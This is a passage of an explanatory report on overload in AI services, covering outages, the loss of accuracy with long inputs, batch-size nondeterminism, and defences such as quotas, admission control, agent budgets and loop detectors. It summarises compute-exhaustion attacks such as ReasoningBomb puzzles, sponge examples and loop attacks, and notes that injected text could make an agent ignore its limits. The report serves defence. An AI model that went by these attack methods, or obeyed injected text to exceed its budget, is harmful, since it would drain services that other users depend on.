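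The outage of 11 December 2024 shows how a fault can overload a service without any increase in users. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to new telemetry software, which collects measurements about other software. OpenAI ran its services on clusters of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. The telemetry made every machine in a cluster send requests to the part of Kubernetes that administers the cluster, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. Doubling the number of machines would therefore roughly quadruple the load, which helps explain why a test cluster showed no problem.

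Stored copies of network addresses hid the damage for up to 20 minutes, long enough for the change to spread to all clusters. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they couldn't remove it because the overload had locked them out of the system they needed. As clusters recovered, many services tried to download resources at the same time and hit their limits again. All of OpenAI's services were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. The company said the cause was neither a security incident nor a recent launch.

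In 2026, several smaller changes sent too much work to too little capacity:

- On 4 March, an internal scheduler ran a large batch of queued actions at once and reduced model capacity for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).
- On 14 July, a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of the available capacity, and OpenAI (2026) reports about 40 minutes of errors.

Defences against attacks can also interrupt a service. On 23 July, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. OpenAI (2026) explains that after the first recovery, the provider's automatic DDoS protection dropped traffic and caused a second wave of failures. The whole incident lasted almost seven hours. In September 2025, badly configured DDoS rules had stopped ChatGPT from displaying responses on up to 20% of page loads, by OpenAI's estimate. An outside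 observer who knew only that DDoS protection was active could easily have assumed there was an attack.

Few of these incidents fit the strict definition of model overloading. The failures of December 2024 and April 2026 began in systems that support the models, so adding model servers would not have fixed them.

### Unexplained outages in autumn 2026

Providers often say they have found the cause of an outage without naming it. DeepSeek's chatbot and API had a partial outage on 15 October from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time. The company announced at 9:06 that it had identified the root cause, but did not answer a question about it, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) reports that some users saw messages that the server was temporarily unavailable.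 An attack, a demand surge or an internal fault could each produce such a message. Yicai Global also lists a disruption of about three hours on 15 September.

IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems lasting 4 hours and 24 minutes. OpenAI acknowledged elevated errors in its updates but gave no cause. DeepSeek's platform was down for 14 minutes on 1 December, and the official update quoted in IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026) said the cause had been identified but did not describe it.

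### How often services fail

Pingoru counted 40 OpenAI incidents in September 2026 and 43 in October. Most were minor, and some were late replies from customer support or problems with advertising accounts. None of the status updates for the 25 incidents listed from 22 October to 14 November attributes the problem to overload or an attack, so the count can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

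Uptime figures measure the effect on users more directly. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed uptime of 99.97% for its APIs and 99.26% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is lower than the figure for any of its 16 components, which suggests that it counts time when any of them had trouble. The conversations component had 99.95% uptime, or about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

Outages across the industry appear to have become more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarises a study by the company behind Downdetector, a website where users report problems. The number of high-disruption days on AI platforms rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A high-disruption day is one when reports about a service exceed ten times their usual level.

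Part of that increase may come from having more users to report problems. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 but 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). Its disruptions clustered around demand surges, model releases and periods of instability as use of its coding tools grew. ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

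The number of complaints can also rise while the number of outages falls. Walker reports that Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports about all kinds of services in the week to 16 November 2026, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet the previous 30 days had only three major outages, when five is typical. Experts found no sign that hacking had caused that week's failures.

Even trackers that measure downtime can be inconsistent. International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) cites one that recorded 67 minutes of disruption at DeepSeek in 30 days but also listed a single incident of about three hours in the past month.

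### Have crafted prompts caused an outage?

As of December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly traced an outage to prompts designed to use excessive computation. The attacks reported at OpenAI and DeepSeek were either floods of traffic or of an unspecified type, and the long outputs described earlier came from researchers' tests.

The closest match is a ChatGPT outage on 30 July, when, according to OpenAI (2026), capacity was "insufficient for the amount of processing required by some conversations". Some users could not start or continue conversations for almost an hour and a half, until engineers added and reallocated capacity. OpenAI did not explain why those conversations needed so much processing. The cause could have been hostile prompts, but it could also have been long documents, difficult questions or a change in how the model worked.

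Outside observers see failed or slow requests, and the error messages can be wrong. During an incident on 2 June 2026, a faulty internal system made OpenAI's servers treat requests as rate-limited and return code 429. OpenAI explains that this code normally means a user has sent too many requests, so users could reasonably have concluded that there was too much traffic.

Only the provider can see how many tokens each account used and what the prompts contained. It has reasons to keep this private, including customer confidentiality and the risk of showing attackers what works. Its investigators might also miss an attack, since the filters in the ReasoningBomb study could barely tell hostile puzzles from ordinary maths problems.

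To establish that crafted prompts caused an outage, a provider would first have to show that a small set of requests used most of the missing capacity. It would then need evidence of intent, such as many new accounts sending variations of the same puzzle, to rule out a class of students working on the same difficult homework.

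## Can too much input or load make answers worse?

An overloaded service can stay up, reply on time and still give worse answers. A single request may contain more text than the model can use well, or many requests may arrive at once and change how the operator's software handles each of them. Researchers have often measured the effect of long inputs, but there is much less evidence that heavy traffic makes answers worse.

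### Why a longer prompt can lower accuracy

A model can lose accuracy long before a prompt reaches the maximum length. One reason is that attention has to cover more text as the prompt grows. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each token's score.

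Suppose one token in a 1,000-token prompt holds the answer, and all the others have an attention score of 0. A score of 6.9 gives that token half of the attention weight. In a 100,000-token prompt, the same score gives it only 1%, and it would need a score of 11.5 to get half. This dilution makes the task harder, but failure isn't certain, because real models have many heads and can learn to produce larger differences in score.

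The added text may also contain distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer. If the bank's model has to find the date of a disputed refund in a merchant's correspondence, a longer file will probably mention more refunds, and a passage about the wrong refund can score as high as a passage about the right one.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests a third possible reason, which is that training on long texts does too little to teach a model that important information can be anywhere in them. The researchers generated questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with each answer in one or more segments of about 128 tokens. After training on these questions, an existing model missed much less of the information in the middle of a text, which supports this explanation.

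Training on longer stretches of text is not a reliable remedy. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), longer training windows helped up to a point, but performance tended to level off or fall once the window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples.

### From "Lost in the Middle" to "Context Rot"

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave the problem its best-known name. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes the earlier paper's two tests. In one, the researchers placed a document containing the answer at different positions among documents without it. In the other, models had to find the value paired with a given key in a long list. Accuracy was lowest when the relevant text was in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position.

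Later tests found somewhat different patterns. *HELMET* (2024) used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. But *General Decision Models* (2026) still found the original pattern in three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

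Longer tests are often harder in other ways, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval company Chroma, kept the question and answer fixed and added only irrelevant text. It covered 18 models, eight input lengths and 11 positions for the answer. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the wording of the answer was less similar to the question. The answer's position made no notable difference.

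Chroma also tested distractors. For a question about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, these included a professor's advice and the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. GPT models often gave confident wrong answers, while Claude models tended to abstain.

Dilution can't explain all of the results. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the irrelevant text, which didn't change its length. Chroma offers no firm explanation for the improvement.

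In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using either the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning improved both scores, but the short version still scored higher. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the full history did not give the dates needed to answer, although it did. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that selecting text works better than sending all of it, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

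### How much of the effect remains

By late 2026, the best models could find a particular passage in several hundred thousand tokens with almost no errors. They still lost accuracy when an answer depended on combining information from the whole input.

Other models lose accuracy much earlier. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models, many from 2025 or before, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

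The leading models have improved quickly, according to the companies' own tests. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on MRCR, in which a model must pick out one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. In June, Anthropic published results on GraphWalks, which fills the prompt with a network of linked nodes. The model must find either a given node's parents (the nodes that link directly to it) or all the nodes a certain number of steps away.

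| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR (256,000–512,000 tokens, then up to 1 million) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| MRCR (same lengths) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GraphWalks, parents (256,000 tokens, then 1 million) | GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| GraphWalks, parents (same lengths) | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| GraphWalks, several steps (same lengths) | GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
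| GraphWalks, several steps (same lengths) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 lost about 2.5 points when it only had to find a node's parents, but nearly 12 when it had to follow links over several steps. Some of this loss occurs because a longer prompt contains a larger network to search, which makes the task itself harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models has no newer GraphWalks figures, because the only long-context test it lists is a programming one.

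*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared finding a fact with two harder skills. In state tracking, a model follows a series of changes, such as swaps of cups that have balls under them. In pattern learning, it predicts something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from their past games.

Accuracy at finding facts changed little with input length. On the harder tasks, some models lost up to 80% of their original score as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even the five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better on three of the state-tracking tasks than simple strategies such as guessing.

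The state-tracking results combine the effects of length and extra work. A model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through 100 swaps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. The researchers also told models not to use code, which an agent could use to follow the swaps exactly. Pattern learning gives better evidence about length because extra examples should make the predictions easier. Some models improved at first, but accuracy generally fell at the longest inputs.

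*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did well on several simple tasks with inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but that their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became more complex.

Asking for more output in one request may have a similar effect. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts about healthcare software from web pages and supports each with a quotation. The model joined separate pieces of text instead of copying a continuous passage in 6% of quotations when it had to report one fact, and in 15% when it had to report four to seven. Pages with more facts may also be harder to read, so the number of facts may not explain the whole difference.

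None of these evaluations tested documents padded on purpose, but the results suggest a risk for the bank, because merchants control the length of the files they send. A dishonest merchant could bury an awkward fact in 300 pages of genuine correspondence, and the model might miss it without slowing down or reporting an error.

### How heavy traffic could change an answer

Traffic doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can affect an answer only through the system that runs the model.

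An operator short of capacity may lower the limit on generated tokens, and a reasoning model may then run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Yen and colleagues saw this happen under a fixed limit, without heavy traffic. One Qwen model ran out while writing out the 817th cup swap. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improved some results, but raising it to 32,000 helped little more, so the limit explains only some of the failures. A missing answer is easy to notice, but if the software forces the model to answer when it reaches the limit, the user may not know that the reasoning was incomplete.

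The operator may also send some requests to a smaller fallback model. If the main model is right 90% of the time and the fallback 80%, sending 30% of requests to the fallback lowers overall accuracy to 87%. The bank might not notice such a small drop unless it records which model handled each case.

Some commercial services do fall back to weaker models, but in the clearest public example the trigger is the content of a request rather than load. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses certain requests, such as some about biology or cybersecurity, or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user in either case. No provider appears to have documented silently switching users to a weaker model because of heavy traffic.

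In a real-time system, a correct answer can become wrong if it arrives late, as with the slowed object detectors described earlier. If the bank's model takes two minutes to approve a payment, its answer may not account for three more payments made with the same card in that time. Accuracy tests can miss such failures. For example, Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 5 on an organic chemistry test excluded 10 of the 1,260 attempts because they had timed out. This changed the score by at most 0.6 points, but a customer who needed one of those answers would not have received it.

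### Batch size and rounding

Traffic also affects how many requests a server processes together, which can change the text a model generates. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the effect to rounding.

Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

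The programs that do a model's arithmetic often divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, because this is faster. Other people's requests affect the batch size, so they can change the rounding in the calculations behind an answer, even though none of their text gets into it. The differences are tiny, but they can determine which token comes next when two are almost equally likely, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

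Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token, so the text should have been the same every time. Instead, the 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

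With programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, however, a standard server completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the fastest server using such programs took 42. The slower server could therefore handle only about 62% as many requests in the same time, which would make it easier to overload.

The experiment shows that batch size can change an answer, but not that larger batches make answers worse, since both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. The main problem for the bank would be inconsistency, because a borderline payment might pass in one batch and fail in another.

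### The Anthropic faults of 2025

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Many people suspect AI companies of quietly lowering quality when demand is high. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic confirmed that quality had fallen but blamed three software faults. It said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The fault most closely related to load began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing system started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The requests were short, but these servers were configured for an upcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, accidentally misdirected many more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

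About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect many users if they each send many messages. At an error rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 messages has a 33% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent. Here they were not, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some users had many bad answers while others had none.

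A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally made the model produce unsuitable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Unlike the rounding differences that Thinking Machines measured, this fault clearly made answers worse.

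InfoQ (2025), a software news site, also reports that heavy load did not cause any of the three faults. The postmortem therefore shows that the systems that manage load can lower quality by mistake, but it is not evidence that overload itself lowered quality. The third fault could in principle have become more or less common as traffic changed the batch sizes, but Anthropic does not report such a pattern. Outsiders can't directly check Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality on purpose.

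The users were right that something had changed, but the cause was not clear from their reports. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

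Anthropic's own tests also failed to show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small faults are also hard to detect with such tests. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, a score with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If a fault makes the answers to 0.8% of requests wrong, the average falls by only 0.64 points, too little to stand out. If it affects 16% of requests and lowers their accuracy to 60%, the average falls by 3.2 points, which the test would probably detect. However, the test would have to run on the servers that customers use, since a routing fault would not appear anywhere else. Anthropic said it would start running such tests continuously on its live systems.

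## How can operators detect and contain overload?

Operators contain overload by limiting how much work one request, account or task can cause, and by deciding in advance what to drop when demand still exceeds capacity. OWASP recommends most of the common measures, such as input-size checks, rate limits, timeouts and limits on queued actions, but gives no test results for them. Measures that act earlier in a request's path waste less computation.

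### Checks before the model starts

The server first authenticates the request, because it can't enforce an account's limits without knowing which account sent the request. It then checks the size of the input, which it should measure in tokens instead of characters because unusual strings can split into many tokens. This check stops an oversized document, but not a short puzzle that leads to a very long output.

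The simplest rate limit caps the number of requests per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, point out that two customers can send the same number of requests but create different amounts of work, as when one's requests have 2,000 tokens and the other's have 200. Such a limit also holds back busy customers when machines are idle. Counting tokens instead of requests solves the first problem. In a common version, each account has an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and every request draws on it.

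The server knows a request's input length at the start but its output length only at the end. If it deducts output tokens from a customer's quota only at the end, a customer with 10,000 tokens left could send 100 requests at once, each producing 20,000 tokens, and use two million tokens before the first deduction. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case at Meta, where a quota system deducted tokens only as responses came back, so it let too much work through and then refused a burst of requests. When usage was near the quota, the system refused a median of 14% of attempts even though the chips had idle time.

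The server can instead reserve the largest possible output at the start and release whatever the model doesn't use. This prevents the overrun, but honest customers who allow for a long answer reach their limit sooner.

### Quotas and new accounts

An attacker who reaches one account's quota can open another account, so the protection from per-account quotas depends on how easily they can create accounts and how much each new one may use. The ReasoningBomb study by Liu and colleagues assumes that attackers will spread their prompts over many accounts.

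Suppose an attacker spends 50 cents to open an account, including a phone number for verification, and generates 200,000 tokens before the provider closes it. If a million tokens cost the provider $10, the attacker has spent 50 cents to cost the provider $2. Limiting new accounts to 50,000 tokens reduces the provider's loss to 50 cents, and requiring a payment card makes each account more expensive to open. Both measures also make the service less convenient for honest new users.

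A provider can apply a joint limit to accounts that share a card, device or network address. But thousands of honest people at a university may share one network address, and a well-funded attacker can rent many.

### Refusing work early

Admission control means deciding, before work starts, whether to accept, delay or reject a request. The best evidence for it comes from Meta, where a system described by Novotny and colleagues sends more than 300 million requests a day to language models that analyse posts and live video.

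In a controlled test, one model server received about twice as many requests as it could handle. Without a limit on the number of requests inside the server, it stayed fully busy, but the number it completed in time fell to zero and never recovered, because it was processing requests whose senders had already given up. With a limit, completions held steady. Refusing requests promptly solved the problem, but dropping or cancelling them just before they reached the model did not.

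The same thing happened in production. Before the engineers limited the number of requests, the 99th-percentile response time (the time that the slowest 1% of requests exceed) rose from 5 to 511 seconds. They then capped each copy of the model at 140 requests, slightly more than the 128 it could process together, so that a new request was ready whenever one finished. After the server began refusing requests above that limit, there were no timeouts for six days.

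Nobody waits for an answer from this system, so refused work can sit in a queue for hours. The bank in the earlier examples can't delay a card payment that long, so it needs a rule for payments that the model doesn't process, such as approving small ones and declining the rest.

A limit on the number of requests may not protect memory. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes a common practice of accepting a request if it fits in memory now, without reserving room for its key-value cache to grow. Under this practice, a server with room for a million tokens would accept 900 requests with 1,000-token prompts. If each answer is also 1,000 tokens long, the requests will eventually need room for 1.8 million tokens.

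A fixed limit also becomes outdated as machines fail or requests get longer. Meta's system adjusts its sending rate every 15 seconds. If the server rejects no more than 2% of attempts, the rate rises by 3%. If it rejects more, the rate falls by 1%, or by 15% when rejections pass 50% of attempts and by 50% when they pass 65%. After a 40% loss of capacity, the rate takes about 13 minutes to fall to the new level.

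This slowdown also prevents the flood of retries that can keep a service overloaded, because refused requests go out again only as fast as the server accepts them. The system ignores timeouts when it sets the rate, because an early version that counted them slowed down during network delays even when work was waiting and machines were free.

### What an output cap achieves

Once the model starts, a cap on reasoning and answer tokens limits how much compute any single request can use. Its effect follows from the earlier formula for the hostile share of compute, *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the hostile fraction of requests and *k* is the ratio of compute used by a hostile request to that used by an ordinary one.

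Suppose honest requests average 1,000 tokens, one request in ten is hostile, and compute is proportional to tokens. With a cap of 32,000 tokens per request, a hostile request can use up to *k* = 32 times as much compute as the average honest one, so attackers can take up to 3.2/(3.2 + 0.9), or 78%, of the total. A cap of 4,000 tokens limits them to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Keeping their share at or below half requires a cap of at most 9,000 tokens.

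The lower cap would also cut off answers to many of the competition maths problems mentioned earlier, which took about 12,000 tokens on average. A user who receives an incomplete answer may send the request again, which uses another 4,000 tokens. An operator can set a low default and allow longer outputs for customers with a payment history, or for tasks that need them.

A timeout limits how long a request can take, but it saves computation only if it cancels the work. If a program stops waiting but the server keeps generating, the server wastes the rest of that computation. Timeouts also need to suit the length of the queue. In a Meta test that allowed up to 300 requests to wait behind each batch, 15.4% of attempts timed out. Lowering that limit to 100 requests, without changing the timeout, reduced this to 1.6%.

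### Sharing a server fairly

Fair scheduling limits what one customer can take from the others without a preset quota. The Virtual Token Counter, which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a running total of the service each customer has received, and can give output tokens more weight because they take more computation. When the batch has room, the server takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model generates tokens, so it doesn't need to predict an answer's length.

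The scheduler raises a customer's service total when they return after a pause, so nobody can save up unused service and claim it all at once. Sheng and colleagues proved that the difference in service between two customers who always have requests waiting stays within a fixed bound. That bound is at most twice the smallest that any scheduler could guarantee without leaving the server idle.

If nine honest customers and one attacker all have requests waiting, the attacker gets about a tenth of the service, however long the outputs are. If the attacker opens nine accounts, that share rises to half. The scheduler also doesn't interrupt a request once it has started, so a long one keeps its place in the batch until it ends or reaches the cap.

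*Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts alone can't measure fairness, and uses two counters, one for fairness to users and one for resource use.

Prefix caching reduces the computation needed for repeated input. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions, the server can keep the key-value cache for that text and reuse it. The agent in the earlier example read 2.95 million tokens over 50 calls, but only 108,000 of them were new. Perfect caching would avoid processing the rest again, although each new token would still attend to the whole text and the cache would still take up memory. Caching doesn't shorten outputs, and an attacker can defeat it by changing the beginning of every prompt.

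### Budgets for a whole agent run

Because an agent can make hundreds of calls, the operator needs a budget for the whole run that covers input and output tokens, calls, elapsed time and money. The program that runs the agent should enforce this budget, because text in a web page or tool result could cause the model to ignore a limit set in its instructions.

Before each call, the program checks whether the remaining budget covers the input and the longest permitted answer. With a budget of 500,000 input tokens, the agent in the example would stop after 18 calls instead of 50. Any agents it starts should draw on the same budget, since a separate budget for each would let the total grow without limit. The program should also end any background processes when the run ends.

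A budget of five times the normal input would have stopped the largest Clawdrain run before it had used a third of its tokens. The runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash would have stayed within that budget because they used less than three times the normal amount. A tighter budget would stop those runs too, but it would also interrupt more legitimate tasks that turn out to be difficult. Pausing to ask the user is often better than stopping outright, especially if the agent has already changed files or sent a payment.

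Budgets for an account or company work similarly, but an attacker who uses up a shared monthly budget early in the month stops the service for everyone. Separate limits for each customer or task reduce this risk, and an alert at half the budget gives the operator time to respond.

### When demand still exceeds capacity

Load shedding means rejecting some work so that the rest can finish on time. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, designed a scheduler that does this using a stress score, which combines the provider's load, the queue and recent delays. As the score rises, the scheduler first delays requests with long predicted outputs, then rejects the longest of these, and later rejects the others too. It never rejects short requests.

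In tests on a simulated provider, with answer lengths taken from real chatbot conversations, the full scheduler cut the 95th-percentile response time for short requests from 1.45 seconds to 0.33 seconds. It also raised the share of requests that met their deadline from 78% to 90%. The simulation was based partly on timings from only 18 calls to a commercial model.

This approach depends on predicting the length of each answer. Yuan and colleagues found that it tolerated prediction errors of up to 60%, but the answer to a hostile puzzle that looks like a short question could be many times longer than predicted. The scheduler would then protect the attack along with the requests that really are short.

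Priority classes let the operator choose which work waits. At Meta, during a four-day surge of extra work, 99% of the highest-priority items met their 30-minute goal over the last three days. In the two lowest classes, 44% to 55% met their goals. The bank could put card payments first and its review of old accounts last. It should assign the classes itself, because customers who can choose their own priority have a reason to mark all their work as urgent.

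A smaller fallback model can keep more of the service running. Suppose the bank's load is 1.2 and the fallback needs a fifth of the main model's compute per case. Sending it 30% of cases lowers the load to about 0.91, so the queue can shrink. In the earlier example, the same change reduced accuracy from 90% to 87%. The bank should record which model handled each case so it can recheck the doubtful ones later.

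Autoscaling protects availability by adding machines when demand rises, but it adds them for hostile requests as well as honest ones. If one request in ten is hostile and the cap is 32,000 tokens, an operator who adds enough machines to serve everyone may pay for about 4.6 times the compute that honest users need. Setting a maximum number of machines limits the expense, but the operator then has to shed any load above their capacity.

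New machines also take time to start. At Meta, a new copy of a model took a median of 136 to 159 seconds to load, and two planned expansions took 13 and 27 minutes. In the bank's overload, about 900 more cases would join the queue in 136 seconds.

Keeping enough machines for peak demand is expensive. One Meta workload needed 25 chips for its average demand but at least 99 to serve its busiest hour without delay. Meta ran it on 45 because the work could be delayed.

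### What to monitor

The most direct measure of overload is the number of requests completed before their deadline, because a server can be fully busy while finishing nothing in time, as in Meta's test. Other signals help locate the cause.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tail latency, such as the 99th percentile | Long delays that an average hides | The cause of the delay |
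| Input, reasoning and answer tokens per request | Costlier requests at a constant traffic level | Tools and background processes |
| Queue length and age of the oldest request | Demand above capacity, before timeouts begin | Requests that the server refused |
| Cache memory in use | Long requests filling the server | How much more memory current requests will need |
| Spending by account and by task | Stolen keys and runaway agents | An attack spread over many accounts |

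An operator can compare each signal with its usual level for that hour and day. A jump in tokens per request with no change in traffic suggests a different problem from a jump in both. Neither pattern proves an attack, since a new feature or the start of exam season could have the same effect.

### Why most alarms can be false

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from a seemingly accurate detector can be false. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile requests while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

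Blocking every flagged account would therefore mostly punish honest users. A milder response, such as lower priority or a tighter cap, does less harm when the detector is wrong.

Operators can also reduce false alarms by combining evidence from several requests, for example by acting only when a detector flags at least three of an account's last 20. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest account has about a 0.1% chance of meeting that threshold. If one account in 1,000 is hostile, about half of these alarms would be correct. But errors often aren't independent, because someone who asks hard maths questions every day may set off the detector every day. An attacker can also stay below the threshold by sending only two requests from each account.

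### Defences tested against attacks

Few defences have been tested against an attacker. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found that most methods for limiting excessive generation aim to make ordinary use more efficient, and only a smaller group explicitly defends against attacks. It describes defences for autonomous agents as largely unexplored.

The difference matters because an efficient model isn't necessarily harder to overload. Suppose a new method halves the length of honest answers in the example above but not hostile ones. Total compute falls by 11%, but a hostile answer now uses 64 times as much compute as an honest one, up from 32, and the attackers' share of compute rises from 78% to 88%. A method that also shortens hostile answers would help, but its developers have to test it on hostile prompts to know whether it does.

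The simplest loop detector looks for repeated phrases. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested one on 50 outputs from models trapped in loops. It caught 68% when it looked for repeated sequences of three items, but only 36% with sequences of seven. This kind of detector can't catch a long answer that never repeats itself.

In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise loops from a model's internal activity. Across six open models, it was 95.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal outputs. If one request in 1,000 led to a loop, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every loop.

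Detecting a loop before it starts is harder. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal states of eight reasoning models for signs that they were about to repeat themselves. The method predicted 64% to 76% of loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens in advance, but also flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Those outputs came from tasks chosen to provoke loops, so the false-alarm rate could be lower on everyday requests, but stopping a quarter of normal answers would be unacceptable in most services.

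*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines detection with scheduling. The system compares the running time, memory use and length of each completed request with those of past honest requests. Users whose requests look abnormal lose reputation, so they wait longer and get a lower soft limit on output. Once a response passes that limit, the system makes the model more likely to produce the token that ends it.

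In simulations with three existing attacks on six open models, detection had an average F1 of at least 0.97. The scores aren't fully consistent, since one model has perfect precision and recall but an F1 of 0.95. Honest users got more than four times the throughput they had under first-come, first-served scheduling, and more than twice what they had when users took turns.

The main test had only ten users with five requests each. New users start with a full reputation, so the first request from a new account can run to the system-wide maximum, and an attacker with many accounts could exploit this repeatedly. When there was no attack, one 70-billion-parameter model took 67% longer to finish the same work under this system than under first-come, first-served scheduling, although four of the other five models were faster.

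**Energy cut-offs.** According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the researchers who introduced sponge examples proposed stopping any inference that uses more than a set amount of energy. They also recommended designing real-time systems for the worst case, with a fallback if the model fails. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) still lists cut-offs as a defence and notes that they end the request with an error.

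A cut-off would easily stop a translation that takes thousands of times longer than usual. It would work poorly against the flat images described earlier, which activate only about 20% more neurons than ordinary photographs. A threshold low enough to stop them would also reject legitimate pictures with large areas of one colour. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) suggests monitoring the share of active neurons as a warning sign, but reports that some attacks that reduce sparsity withstand activation thresholds.

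Pruning, which removes parts of a network, limits the extra work an attacker can cause. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) found in simulations that pruning lowered energy use and delay in both clean and sponge-poisoned models. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy.

Operators can retrain object detectors to resist attacks that overload them with false objects. *Can't Slow me Down* retrained YOLO detectors on images altered to create such objects, concentrating on the background, where this is easiest. On a small Nvidia computer, the retraining raised processing speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, enough for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

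The defense's effect on precision depended on the images. On a set of everyday photographs, it lowered one detector's average precision without an attack from 73.3% to 68.9% and raised its precision under one attack from 7.5% to 61.3%. On driving scenes, it lowered precision without an attack from 50.7% to 34.6%. The defense would let a car with this detector respond on time during an attack, but the car would miss more objects in ordinary driving.

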